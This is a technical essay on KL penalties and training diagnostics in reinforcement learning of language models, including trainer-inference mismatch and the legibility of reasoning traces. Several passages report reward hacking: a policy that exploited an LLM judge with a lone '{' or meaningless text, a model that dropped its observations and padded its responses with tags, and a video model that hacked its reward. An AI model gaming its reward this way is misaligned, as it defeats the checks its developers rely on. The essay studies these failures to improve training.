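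The same recipe gives a fixed score of −1 to any response without an end-of-text token, because the reward model's score is meaningful only at that token. A bug that removes the token would therefore give good summaries bad scores. If the number of end-of-text tokens falls while the samples still end normally, the code that truncates and masks responses is the first place to look.

Padding on the left instead of the right should make almost no difference. Hugging Face measured an average change in reward of about 0.0005 with a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model. A much larger change suggests that the position numbers include the padding. In the earlier reproduction of OpenAI's 2019 code, Hugging Face matched the original logits exactly by padding on the left and supplying the correct position numbers.

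### Same weights, different probabilities

Most training systems generate rollouts with one program, often called the inference engine, and compute gradients with another. The two should give every token the same probability, but differences in implementation can prevent this, as Zhong, Ling and colleagues (2026) note in *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. *Stale but Stable* separates this effect from the effect of stale weights:

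log π − log μ = (log π − log π_old) + (log π_old − log μ)

The trainer computes both log π and log π_old, so the first bracket contains only the effect of weight updates. The second contains the difference between the two programs when they use the same weights, which can come from their kernels, number formats or handling of cached results.

The trainer should compute the log-probabilities of both the policy and the reference model for the KL penalty. If the policy's log-probabilities come from the inference engine instead, the penalty also includes the mismatch between the engine and the trainer. *Stale but Stable* reports a trainer-to-rollout KL of about 0.001 nats per token, which would add up to about 10 nats over a 10,000-token response. At β = 0.05, a policy still identical to the reference model would lose about half a point of reward on that response, and more on longer ones.

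The run's own step-zero value is a better baseline than a number from another system, because 0.001 isn't a universal standard. According to *Stale but Stable*, the KL between the programs can differ by orders of magnitude between GPU generations. verl-omni's *Common Pitfalls*, a troubleshooting page for a library that also trains flow-matching models, gives about 0.00003 as the unavoidable difference. It also describes a precision bug that pushed the average importance ratio below 1 at the first step, with all the clipping on the lower side.

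The mismatch is much larger in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks, called experts. A tiny rounding difference can change which experts the model uses. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training—Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, loaded the same weights into vLLM and a trainer and compared the most probable tokens at 6,000 positions:

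| | Conventional model, 14 billion parameters | Mixture-of-experts model |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities that differ by more than 0.5 nats | 0.003% | 9.87% |
| Largest difference, in nats | 1.00 | 10.47 |

The comparison included up to 256 tokens at each position, many of which a sampler would rarely draw, so such gaps are less common in training than in this comparison. On average, the two programs chose different experts in 3.69 of the 24 layers. Even when they chose the same experts in every layer, 4.51% of the differences exceeded 0.5 nats, so different expert choices at the current token can't be the only cause.

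A large mismatch between the sampler and the trainer on a single token can be enough to cause trouble, even if it barely changes the average. *LongCat-Next* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026), a report on a model for text, images and audio, describes responses in which the sampler gave one token a probability above 0.4 and the trainer gave it about 0.01. The probabilities of the other tokens differed by only about 0.001. In a 1,000-token response, that one token would raise the average difference from 0.001 to just 0.0014.

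The team links such tokens to collapse. During training on image understanding, entropy and the mismatch rose together, and the rollouts filled with garbled tokens, which training then made more likely. Importance-sampling corrections delayed the rise in entropy by only a few steps. The team instead discarded every response that had unusually high entropy or contained a token whose two probabilities differed by more than a set threshold. The report doesn't separate the effects of the two filters, but the example supports logging the largest gap as well as the average.

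Some summary statistics miss this kind of token altogether. Swift's *training inference mismatch* page, from the documentation of another training library, recommends tracking the effective sample size of the importance weights, w = π/μ:

ESS = 1 / E[ (w/E[w])² ]

The effective sample size, as a fraction of the number of tokens, equals 1 when all the weights are the same. If 999 tokens have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 40, it falls to 0.42. If that one token instead has a weight of about 0.01/0.4, or 0.025, like the token in *LongCat-Next*, it only falls to 0.999.

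### What to log during training

| Quantity | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Average k1 and average k3, per token | k1 below zero, or a lasting gap between the two |
| Largest positive and negative token log-ratios | A sudden new extreme |
| Entropy per token | A steady climb or a collapse towards zero |
| Response length and the share of responses that end by themselves | More responses reaching the length limit |
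| Probability that the sampler discards, 1 − π(S) | Growth over time |
| Average and largest gap between trainer and sampler | Spikes above the step-zero value |

The difference k3 − k1 is the average of r − 1, where r is π_ref/π. With fresh rollouts and full sampling, it should be zero apart from noise, so it can reveal a mismatch even when k1 is positive. In the earlier top-2 example with a shrinking tail, k1 was 0.065 nats and looked plausible, but k3 was only 0.002. A small batch may lack the rare tokens with a large r, so it is worth repeating the comparison on a larger batch before looking for a bug.

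It helps to save the token and some surrounding text for the log-ratios that are largest in magnitude. A large positive log-ratio may indicate gibberish. A large negative one makes k3 spike, but the token is usually an ordinary word.

The average KL per token can hide a repetition loop because the average falls as the loop gets longer and the text gets worse. In the earlier example, it is 0.64 nats per token with 80 looping tokens, but only 0.12 with 800. Developers should therefore also log the total KL for each response.

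*Stale but Stable* shows that even a small trainer-to-rollout KL can be a warning sign. When the inference engine received new weights only every eight steps, the KL spiked above 0.0028 and the average absolute log-ratio exceeded 0.03. The benchmark score peaked near 0.34 and had fallen to about 0.14 by step 449. With new weights at every step, the mismatch stayed in a narrow band and the score stayed near 0.30. Each setting was run only once, so these results don't establish a general threshold.

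Similar names in a log can refer to different quantities. In TRL's PPO trainer, as Hugging Face explains, `objective/kl` compares the policy with the reference model, while `policy/approxkl_avg` compares consecutive policies. `objective/entropy` sums the negative log-probabilities of the tokens in each response, so it rises with length, whereas `policy/entropy_avg` is computed from the logits during the update. To check `objective/kl`, an auditor can divide `objective/non_score_reward` by β, which should give the same value with the opposite sign.

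### Reading samples in two ways

Logged numbers can't replace reading the text. Developers should read two sets of responses to the same prompts, one sampled with the rollout settings and one from the policy's full distribution. Only the second set shows damage to tokens that the rollout sampler discards. The reference model also produces some odd tokens under full sampling, so a third set, drawn from its full distribution, helps to separate damage caused by training from problems that were already there.

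A handful of samples isn't enough to reliably catch occasional garbled responses. If one response in 50 is garbled, a random sample of ten will include none of them 82% of the time. With 150 responses, the chance of missing the problem falls to 5%. Adding the longest responses and those with the highest KL makes the search more efficient.

Hugging Face's summarization runs show why the reward can't replace this reading. Two runs with a 1-billion-parameter model reached KLs of around 50 and 85 nats, or at least 0.9 and 1.6 nats per token. Their total reward, after subtracting the KL penalty, was higher than in the other runs, but the policy had started to run words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". GPT-3.5, acting as judge, rated these models' summaries above human-written ones less than 20% of the time. A total reward that keeps rising, which TRL advises looking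 for, is therefore a weak test on its own.

### From symptom to next test

The average log-ratio equals KL(μ ‖ π_ref) − KL(μ ‖ π), so apart from noise, it can't fall further below zero than KL(μ ‖ π), the KL between sampler and trainer. In the four-token example, k1 was −0.31 nats and KL(μ ‖ π) was 0.42. If the log shows a similar k1 but a KL(μ ‖ π) of, say, 0.001, the inference engine is probably recording its log-probabilities before truncation.

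A rising KL can be harmless. The RLHF Book's lecture on regularization shows a training run of OLMo-2-7B, an open model, with no KL penalty. Over about a million rollouts, the reward climbed while the KL rose and then fluctuated, which the lecture describes as healthy. The KL curve alone can't show whether the text stayed readable.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| KL above or below zero before the first update | Dropout, temperature, masks, precision or weights differ between the two models | Score one batch twice with each model, in 32-bit precision and without padding |
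| Average KL below zero by more than noise | Truncation, a banned end-of-text token, unmasked padding or stale rollouts | Score a fresh batch drawn with full sampling and no minimum length, with padding masked |
| Sudden k3 spikes while k1 stays steady | An ordinary word that the policy has made rare, or an engine mismatch on one token | Find the token and compare the sampler's probability with the trainer's: if both are low, the policy has changed; if only the trainer's is low, suspect the engines |
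| Flat KL with looping text | Repeated tokens that the reference model also finds likely | Measure repetition directly, and check whether the reference model loops on the same prompts |
| Rising KL with readable text | A change of style or useful learning, spread over many tokens | Check where the largest log-ratios fall, and read samples from the full distribution |
| Entropy and the trainer–sampler gap rising together | Garbled tokens entering the training data | Inspect the responses with the largest single-token gaps, and leave them out of a short trial run |
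| Good text with the rollout settings, bad text with full sampling | Damage to tokens that the sampler discards | Plot 1 − π(S) over the run, and check whether the trainer applies the sampler's mask |

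## Why many reasoning recipes drop the KL term

Setting β to zero removes the penalty, so training no longer needs a reference model or an estimate of the KL. Many developers who train reasoning models on verifiable rewards now do this. They argue that a checked answer is harder to game than a learned reward, that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long reasoning anyway, and that the reference model uses memory and computation. Among the influential early recipes, only *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) supports the choice with its own comparison.

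### Checked answers and learned rewards

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which introduced Dr. GRPO, makes the first argument most clearly. In RLHF, the penalty keeps the policy close to text that the reward model can score reliably. A program that compares a final answer with the known solution works equally well on unfamiliar text, so this reason for the penalty no longer applies. The paper assumes β = 0 throughout and doesn't test nonzero values. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) extends the argument to rewards that combine correctness with a length penalty, since a program can measure both.

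I find this argument convincing about the accuracy of the reward, but the KL penalty also helps keep the text readable. With β = 0, garbled working that ends in the right number gets the same reward as a fluent solution.

The argument also fails when the checker is a language model. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a run in which a fine-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter model judged the answers. The policy learned to exploit this checker by outputting a single character such as "{" or long stretches of meaningless text, and training eventually collapsed. Such a reward has the weaknesses of any learned reward, even if the task is mathematics and every question has a known answer.

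### How far reasoning has to move

*DAPO* (2025), an open recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, says that a model learning long reasoning can diverge significantly from the initial model, so the KL term isn't necessary. *Magistral* (2025), the report on Mistral's first reasoning model, says that under GRPO the policy diverges substantially even with the penalty. *QwenLong-L1* (2025), a recipe for reasoning over long documents, drops the term to encourage exploration and cites earlier recipes for the idea.

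But a policy can move far from the reference model through thousands of small style changes while the penalty still discourages the few tokens that are extremely unlikely under that model.

The gradient of k3 may explain what Mistral saw. With k3 in the loss, as in the original GRPO, the gradient's weight on a token that the policy has made more likely never exceeds 1. At β = 0.001, the penalty therefore pushes that token down with a strength of at most 0.001, while the credit from the reward is often around 1. The penalty can outweigh the reward only where that credit averages out to almost nothing, as it does for tokens that don't affect the answer. Large divergence on tokens that do affect the answer is weak evidence of whether the penalty was controlling the others.

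We can calculate how much divergence correct reasoning requires. Suppose the reference model solves a problem once in a million attempts. A policy that writes only those solutions, in their original proportions, has a KL of log(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. Applied to the whole response, the penalty subtracts 0.014 points at β = 0.001 and 0.69 points at β = 0.05, both less than the one-point reward for a correct answer.

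Real training produces a larger KL divergence, because the policy's usual ways of writing also change. A change that adds 0.02 nats per token lowers the reward by 0.2 points over 10,000 tokens at β = 0.001, but by 10 points at β = 0.05. The need to move far is therefore a good argument against a large coefficient, but only a weak one against a small coefficient.

Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) show in *Ignore the KL Penalty!* how a penalty can hold back learning. They trained a small GPT-2 model to add numbers of up to seven digits, writing out its working, and then used reinforcement learning to teach it eight-digit addition. Success depended on a few "critical tokens", where the model had to handle a digit position it had never seen and a mistake ruined the answer. With the standard penalty, the probability of the right choice at these tokens often fell back to its starting level.

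Despite the title, their solution keeps the penalty. It multiplies each log-ratio by the reference model's confidence at that position, raised to a power b:

[ (H_max − H)/H_max ]^b

H is the entropy of the reference model's next-token distribution, and H_max is the entropy of a uniform one. Suppose the confidence is 0.99 at an ordinary token and 0.86 at a critical one. With b = 10, the penalty keeps 90% of its strength at the ordinary token and 22% at the critical one. The weighted penalty clearly beat the standard one in the experiment. This supports a more selective penalty, at least for a very small model on one artificial task, but doesn't show that β = 0 would do even better.

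### What the reference model costs

The third reason is that the reference model takes extra compute and memory. *Magistral* calls the computation for the reference model unjustified. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a recipe for science and mathematics questions, dropped the penalty because the policy and the reference model together didn't fit in the memory of two H100 GPUs.

That saving is reason enough for a team at the limit of its hardware to drop the KL term, but it is modest for other teams. In a common setup with the Adam optimizer, training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimizer state, while a frozen model in 16-bit precision takes 2. A 7-billion-parameter policy would need about 112 gigabytes and its reference model 14. The reference model also needs only a forward pass over each finished rollout, which takes about a third of the computation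 of the policy's forward and backward passes.

Developers who use LoRA don't need to keep a second copy of the model in memory. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones, so switching off the extra weights restores the starting model. Hu and colleagues dropped the reference model but trained a separate PPO value network as large as the policy. Because training requires gradients and optimizer state, that network takes far more memory than a frozen reference model.

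### Comparisons that favour dropping it

Hu and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model with a KL penalty in the loss, with one in the reward, and with neither. The version with neither had the highest average accuracy across two sets of mathematics problems and one of science questions, and its responses grew the most in length. Training without a KL loss also did better in a second comparison, which started from a Llama model that had already been trained on reasoning examples.

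The paper plots these results but doesn't state the KL coefficients when discussing them, so a smaller penalty might have worked as well as none. Growth in response length is also a doubtful sign of progress here. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* lists Open-Reasoner-Zero among the programs that divide each response's loss by its length, which penalizes long wrong answers less than short ones and so encourages length in wrong answers.

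The 32-billion-parameter version is better evidence that training can work without the KL term. It was trained with neither a KL penalty nor an entropy bonus and reached 48.1% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. DeepSeek's comparable model reached 47.0% after about ten times as many training steps.

*DAPO* doesn't test the effect of dropping the KL term on its own, though developers often cite it for the same conclusion. It reports that accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 30% with ordinary GRPO to 50% with the full recipe, but the table that adds the changes one at a time doesn't include dropping the KL term.

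*DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that the best strength for the KL penalty varies by domain, and that a weak penalty or none can improve performance in mathematics. It doesn't give a breakdown by domain, but the finding helps explain the disagreement, since most published evidence for β = 0 comes from mathematics. DeepSeek also trained its model on general tasks scored by a generative reward model, where the original argument for a penalty still applies.

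### Runs that did worse without it

In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to teach Qwen2-VL, a model that accepts images and video, to answer questions about objects in rooms. Training easily collapsed without a KL penalty, but a coefficient of only 0.0001 prevented this.

Their evidence is a plot of the format reward, which the model earns by putting its reasoning and answer in the right tags. In the plot, the unpenalized model stops following the format, but they give no matching accuracy figures. The learning rate may also have contributed. It was 0.00001 for the 2-billion-parameter model, ten times the rate in *DAPO*, although LoRA training usually uses higher rates.

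One possible explanation for how such a small coefficient could matter is that when every response in a group earns the same reward, GRPO gives them all zero advantage, and the penalty supplies the only gradient. Adam also rescales updates by the recent size of the gradients, so a weak but consistent gradient can have a noticeable effect. As far as I know, nobody has tested this explanation on the team's model. The penalty didn't prevent ordinary reward hacking either. The model learned to leave out its observations while keeping valid tags, and when the team added a reward for length, it padded its responses with more tags.

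Hong, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran a longer comparison in *APO*, using Qwen2.5-VL-3B, another model that accepts images. Without the penalty, accuracy on visual mathematics rose faster at first but later declined, while the penalized run kept improving. The penalized model also did better on general tests of image understanding. Hong and colleagues attribute both results to forgetting.

| Training | MathVista accuracy | MathVerse accuracy |
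|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 35.0% |
| GRPO without KL | 64.1% | 38.9% |
| GRPO with a constant β | 60.5% | 37.5% |
| GRPO with an adaptive β | 66.1% | 40.1% |

This table probably compares each run at its best and leaves out the later decline, since the paper elsewhere gives 66.1% as the adaptive run's peak. The constant penalty looks clearly worse in that comparison.

The adaptive version relaxes the penalty on correct responses to hard questions, which is a sensible way to protect rare successes. It multiplies β by 1 − e^(e(d − 1)) for each correct response, where d is the share of wrong responses in the group. The multiplier is 0.29 when one response in eight is correct and 0.91 when seven are. Wrong responses keep the full penalty.

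A KL penalty helps much less when the reward is bad. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model for being confident in its own code, using four measures of confidence and no external check. They compared β = 0 with β = 0.005. The table gives accuracy and response length at the end of each run.

| Reward for | β = 0 | β = 0.005 |
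|---|---|---|
| Distance from a uniform distribution | 9.3%, 607 tokens | 13.0%, 1,460 tokens |
| Low entropy at each token | 13.9%, about 8,100 tokens | 12.7%, 1,038 tokens |
| High probability of the sampled tokens | 13.9%, about 8,000 tokens | 14.2%, 1,170 tokens |
| A large gap between the top two tokens | 13.3%, about 8,180 tokens | 14.1%, 1,170 tokens |

The model started with responses of about 7,300 tokens, so every run ended in some kind of collapse. Jin and colleagues conclude that the penalty can make a run collapse into short responses instead of maximum-length ones. I am not sure that it does. In their main results, all four unpenalized methods had responses of 731 to 1,049 tokens at step 100, so the penalized runs may just have stopped at an earlier stage. The first row has a similar problem, since it compares step 200 without the penalty to step 80 with it.

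When the reward came from running test cases, GRPO stayed stable without a KL penalty, and its responses were 5,300 to 5,800 tokens long. In this study, a reliable reward mattered far more than the KL term.

The KL penalty had its largest effect in an experiment that has little to do with language. Kaddour (2026), in *Target Policy Optimization*, trained a two-layer transformer to reverse strings of two symbols and rewarded it only if the whole string was right. For strings of seven symbols, random guessing succeeds once in 128 attempts. At that length, GRPO ended with an error rate of 14.5% with a KL penalty and 66.6% without one. For eight symbols, the rates were 27.6% and 92.5%.

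That penalty measured the distance from the policy that generated the current batch, not from a frozen reference model. It therefore limited how far each batch could move the policy, which is also the purpose of clipping. The results suggest that such limits help when rewards are rare, but they don't show that a reasoning model needs to stay close to its starting point.

*Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a video generator to solve visual puzzles such as mazes, and found that removing the KL penalty against the starting model could lead to reward hacking if done early in training. A video generator has to keep producing plausible pictures while it learns the task, much as a language model has to keep producing readable text.

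### Small penalties and moving references

Some developers change the strength of the KL penalty during training. Hong and colleagues describe two such methods for models that accept images: MM-Eureka first trains without the penalty and adds it in a second stage, and OThink-MR1 gradually strengthens it. *ProRL* (2025) instead keeps a small penalty and periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. Each reset brings the KL back to zero, so the policy can keep changing.

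A reset also weakens the penalty more than it might seem. If training reaches the optimum before each reset, the first round multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(r/β). The second starts from that result and multiplies by the same factor again. After n rounds,

π_n(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( n · r(x, y)/β )

where π_ref is the original reference model. This is the optimal policy for a single run with a coefficient of β/n. In the earlier example, a gibberish string scored 8 points more than a fluent answer, and its reference log-probability was 240 nats lower. At β = 0.1, the fluent answer is ahead by 160 nats after one round and 80 after two. After three they are level, and after four the gibberish is ahead by 80 nats.

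With rewards of 0 or 1, resetting the reference model is much safer in theory. Each round multiplies the probability of every correct response to a prompt by the same factor, so a fluent correct solution remains more likely than a garbled one by the same ratio as before. In practice, training stops short of the optimum, and the new reference can carry over the policy's flaws, so developers should read samples before each reset.

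### What recipes do in 2026

Recipes still differ on whether to keep the KL term. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), from November, sets the KL coefficient to zero and relies on clipping. Jin and colleagues also use zero by default, as does *Aryabhata 2*. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), from September, keeps a penalty relative to the frozen initial model. These recipes differ in task, model and hardware, so counting them wouldn't show which choice is better.

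### What limits drift when β is zero

Without a reference model, the main limits on the policy are clipping, a small learning rate and fresh rollouts, all of which control how fast it changes.

*DAPO* shows that clipping restricts rare tokens more than common ones. With the usual upper limit of 1.2 on the importance ratio, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012 in one batch. A token at 0.9 could rise to 1.08, which is above the maximum probability of 1, so the limit does not restrict it. *DAPO* raises the upper limit to 1.28 so that rare but useful tokens can grow faster, and *Magistral* adjusts it between 1.26 and 1.28. The higher limit also lets rare garbled tokens grow faster. At the maximum rate, a token could go from a probability of 0.0001 to 0.5 in about 35 batches, compared with 47 under the usual limit.

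*Open-Reasoner-Zero* makes only one policy update per batch and reports that this worked better than making several. The policy being updated is still the one that generated the rollouts, so the probability ratio is 1 and clipping does almost nothing. Clipping matters much more in *DAPO*, which makes 16 updates per batch.

Both recipes use a learning rate of 0.000001. Adam changes each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per update, so over the 1,200 steps of the 32-billion-parameter Open-Reasoner-Zero run, no weight could move by much more than 0.001. Billions of changes this small can still transform what a model writes if they are coordinated.

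*DeepSeek-V3.2* adds another safeguard, which would also work without a KL penalty. It leaves a response out of the policy loss if its advantage is negative and the average of log(π_old/π) over its tokens exceeds a threshold. π_old is the probability that the inference engine recorded, so the test covers both stale weights and differences between the inference and training programs. DeepSeek found that this stabilized some runs. Such safeguards matter most with stale rollouts, since Shah and colleagues' asynchronous runs were unstable without a KL penalty.

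None of these limits pulls the policy back once it has moved. Suppose a token has no effect on the reward, and noise moves its log-probability up or down by 0.01 nats at each update. After 10,000 updates, the typical drift is 1 nat, and it keeps growing with the square root of the number of updates. If a penalty removed 0.1% of the accumulated drift at each update, the typical drift would level off at about 0.22 nats, however long training ran.

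## Whether dropping the KL term makes text harder to read

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from early 2025, is a well-known example of a model that produced text people found hard to read after reinforcement learning on checked answers. DeepSeek trained it with a KL penalty, so a missing penalty can't have been the cause.

A response can be hard to read for three reasons. It may be gibberish. It may mix languages, which makes it harder for most readers but not for someone who knows all of them. Or it may be grammatical and in one language, but so dense or oddly phrased that it takes effort to follow.

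The best evidence that a KL penalty keeps text readable comes from Jaques and colleagues, whose chatbots people rated for fluency, and from Ziegler and colleagues, whose model produced gibberish without the penalty. Neither team based its rewards on checking answers for correctness. There is much less evidence for reasoning models.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero's mixed languages

DeepSeek started from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first fine-tuning it on worked examples. The rewards checked only the final answer and the tags around the reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the report on the resulting model and its successor, says the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one response.

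DeepSeek used a KL coefficient of 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. The run lasted 10,400 steps, so it used 26 reference models in turn. In theory, this weakens the penalty to that of a run without resets and with a coefficient of 0.001/26, or about 0.00004.

Even the full coefficient does little to discourage switching languages. Suppose that midway through an English solution, the base model, which serves as the reference, gives Chinese a probability of one in 100,000 at the next token. A policy that always switched there would have a log-ratio of 11.5 nats at that token. The Chinese tokens that follow would add little, because the reference model also expects Chinese once the text has switched. At β = 0.001, a reverse-KL penalty would subtract 0.0115 points, so the switch would still increase the expected reward if it raised the chance of a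 correct answer by 1.2 percentage points. DeepSeek put k3 in the loss, which discourages the switch even less than this penalty would.

*DeepSeek-R1* attributes the language mixing to the base model, which was trained on text in several languages, especially English and Chinese. A KL penalty preserves such behavior, and longer reasoning would make the mixing more noticeable even if the rate of switches per token stayed the same. At one switch per 100,000 tokens, 0.5% of 500-token responses contain a switch, compared with 9.5% of 10,000-token responses.

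R1-Zero mixed languages even though it was trained with a KL penalty, but the penalty was weak and its reference model was updated during training. A stronger penalty against a fixed reference might have reduced the mixing.

### Rewards for staying in one language

For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the developers first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning. They then added a language-consistency reward, which is the fraction of words in the reasoning that are in the target language. If the target language is English, reasoning with 50 Chinese words out of 1,000 gets a reward of 0.95.

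DeepSeek tested this reward on a 7-billion-parameter model. Language consistency gradually declined during training without the reward but stayed stable with it. Accuracy with the reward was about the same in mathematics and slightly lower in coding. DeepSeek kept the reward because people prefer the more readable text.

Mistral had the same problem with a recipe that dropped the KL term. *Magistral* reports that in preliminary experiments without language constraints, the outputs often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words, though they remained coherent. Mistral's team translated 10% of its English problems into six other languages and added a bonus of 0.1 when the problem, the reasoning and the answer were all in the same language. To check this, a program removes formulas and code from all three and runs a language classifier on each. A correct, properly formatted answer earns 1.0 without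 the bonus.

The team reports that this left very little language switching and maintained performance on reasoning tasks. The model could also reason in languages that the translated problems didn't cover. The two projects differ in too many ways for a comparison to show how much a KL penalty reduces language mixing, but Mistral's result shows that a model can be trained to keep to one language without the penalty. Microsoft AI found that top-p sampling with mask replay also helped with isolated foreign tokens.

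The reasoning can also switch to another language. Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *MT-R1-Zero*, trained Qwen2.5 models to translate between English and Chinese, with β at zero. In their examples, the models reasoned in English before training and in the target language by step 1,600, even when the target was Japanese, which wasn't part of the training. Someone who reads Japanese may have no trouble with such reasoning, but the reward did not directly favor the switch.

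Feng and colleagues also ran the same training with β at 0 and at 0.01, three times each. The penalty kept responses shorter and barely changed the gains in translation quality. They compared only length and quality, so the results don't show whether the penalty would have kept the reasoning in English.

### Whether mixing languages helps reasoning

DeepSeek's small loss in coding may mean that mixing languages is useful. Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, using logic puzzles in which some speakers always lie and others always tell the truth. They allowed the model to use only tokens from chosen scripts while it reasoned, then let it write the answer freely.

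| Language of the question | Effect of restricting the reasoning to one script |
|---|---|
| English or French | Latin script: about the same accuracy as without restrictions. Chinese script: lower |
| Chinese | Chinese script: about the same accuracy as without restrictions. Latin script: lower |
| Arabic, Hindi or Japanese | Latin or Chinese script: higher accuracy. The question's own script: lowest |

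For Hindi, restricting the reasoning to Latin script raised accuracy by 44% to 115%, depending on the model. But allowing both Latin and Chinese scripts didn't do better than allowing only one, so the advantage seems to come from reasoning in a language the model knows well, not from mixing languages. These results suggest that a developer whose users write in English or Chinese can prevent most mixing without losing much accuracy. The method can't separate languages that share a script, so the results don't cover mixing English with French.

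An earlier experiment, *Logic-RL*, found higher accuracy in responses that didn't mix languages. That is weak evidence that mixing does harm, because harder questions lead to both more mixing and more wrong answers. Wang, Lange and colleagues measured mixing by the entropy of the languages used across the lines of a response, which is zero when every line is in the same language. For one 70-billion-parameter model, the average was 0.11 on elementary mathematics and 0.39 on college mathematics.

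The same study shows that mixing can increase without reinforcement learning. DeepSeek made several smaller reasoning models by fine-tuning existing models on 800,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning at that stage. Entropy on the logic puzzles rose from 0.07 to 0.23 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and increased less in two Qwen models. Training data can therefore transfer mixing from one model to another.

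### Gibberish in reasoning traces

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes before its answer. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, had GPT-4o grade the traces of several models, with higher scores for less legible text. A forum discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, a post about strange reasoning text, gives average scores of 4.59 for R1-Zero, 4.30 for R1 and 3.78 for QwQ, a Qwen reasoning model.

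These scores aren't evidence that dropping the KL term leads to gibberish, because DeepSeek trained both R1-Zero and R1 with a KL penalty. R1's score also depended on which company hosted the model. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist repeated the test with Jose's code and a different host. Both tests used 100 graduate-level science questions, with three responses to each.

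| | Original host | Different host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Responses with a score of 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

On the questions where the original traces had been least legible, 78% of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48% of those from the new host. The first host had probably set up the model badly, which damaged both its text and its answers. Jose accepted that this had contaminated the results and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He thought the Qwen results might be less sensitive to the host, but wasn't confident. The new test didn't include R1-Zero, so that model's score is still in doubt.

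The grading is also uncertain. Jose had heard that GPT-4o gave high illegibility scores to some reasoning that was legible but hard to follow, which would mean that the scores don't reliably separate gibberish from dense text. *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, another forum post, describes similar limitations of AI judges and difficulty reproducing illegible reasoning in open models.

OpenAI's models provide clearer examples of strange text. Its reasoning model o3 wrote phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Participants in the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours* cite a study in which "overshadow" appeared in reasoning up to 60,000 times as often as in ordinary web text. They also quote figures for the share of reasoning tokens in non-Latin scripts: 0.55% for GPT-5.3-Codex, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in place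 of English ones, but they were more common when the reasoning had degraded into loops.

The participants disagree about the cause. One view is that o3's wording drifted because it wasn't rewarded for staying close to human writing. Another is that its odd habits came from flaws in its training and passed to later models through their training data. One participant, who had studied o3's traces, reports that the extreme repetition appeared mostly after later safety training, while earlier versions mainly used words with new meanings. The discussion doesn't include the KL settings for any of these models, so it can't show whether a penalty would have helped.

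*DeepSeek-R1* adds a little evidence that a KL coefficient of 0.001 is not enough to keep text coherent. The second stage of reinforcement learning kept most of the earlier settings, but the developers lowered the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.7 because higher temperatures led to incoherent text.

### Dense text in recent models

Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, looked for grammatical features that earlier research had linked to slow or difficult reading. These include strings of three or more nouns, long distances between related words, rare word pairs, and non-living subjects with verbs that normally need a living one, as in "this asymmetry bites". They collected conversations, coding sessions and essays from fourteen models, nine of them at or near the frontier, and analysed the replies that users see.

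Essays by all nine of those models had more rare word pairs and more inanimate subjects with such verbs than good student essays did. To check whether the content required this wording, Clark and colleagues translated each sentence into Japanese and back. Many of the difficult features became less common, so a simpler wording was often available.

Machine translation tends to replace unusual wording in any text, so it would probably change human writing somewhat too. But the changes were small for two Llama models and much larger for the frontier models, which suggests the models' own style also matters.

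In Olmo 3, an open model, the effects were smallest in the base version, larger in the instruction-tuned version and largest in the reasoning version. This fits the idea that training on checked answers makes text denser. However, the versions differ in their training data as well as their rewards, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of dropping the KL term. The trend also isn't inevitable, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features.

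Reasoning can also leave out steps that a reader needs. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave weaker models incomplete traces and measured how well they could finish the task. They used 84,000 traces from twelve reasoning models. Traces from the best-performing and the most efficient models were the least useful. Each sentence in such a trace may be clear while the argument as a whole is hard to follow. Weaker models are only a stand-in for human readers, but the measure did help predict how well weak monitors could check mathematical and logical reasoning.

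### A controlled test of the KL term

Clark and colleagues also ran the closest thing to a direct test. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, to turn structured descriptions of events into single English sentences. A program checked whether each sentence had the right content and format. Many events could be described in two equally correct ways, such as "knew the answer was wrong" and "knew that the answer was wrong".

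A correct sentence earned 1 point, minus a length penalty λ for every token. The researchers used GRPO for 500 steps, with β at 0 or 0.04 and λ at 0, 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1. They ran each combination with three random seeds, for 24 runs in all. They didn't divide the rewards by their standard deviation, because doing so would have exaggerated small differences in length.

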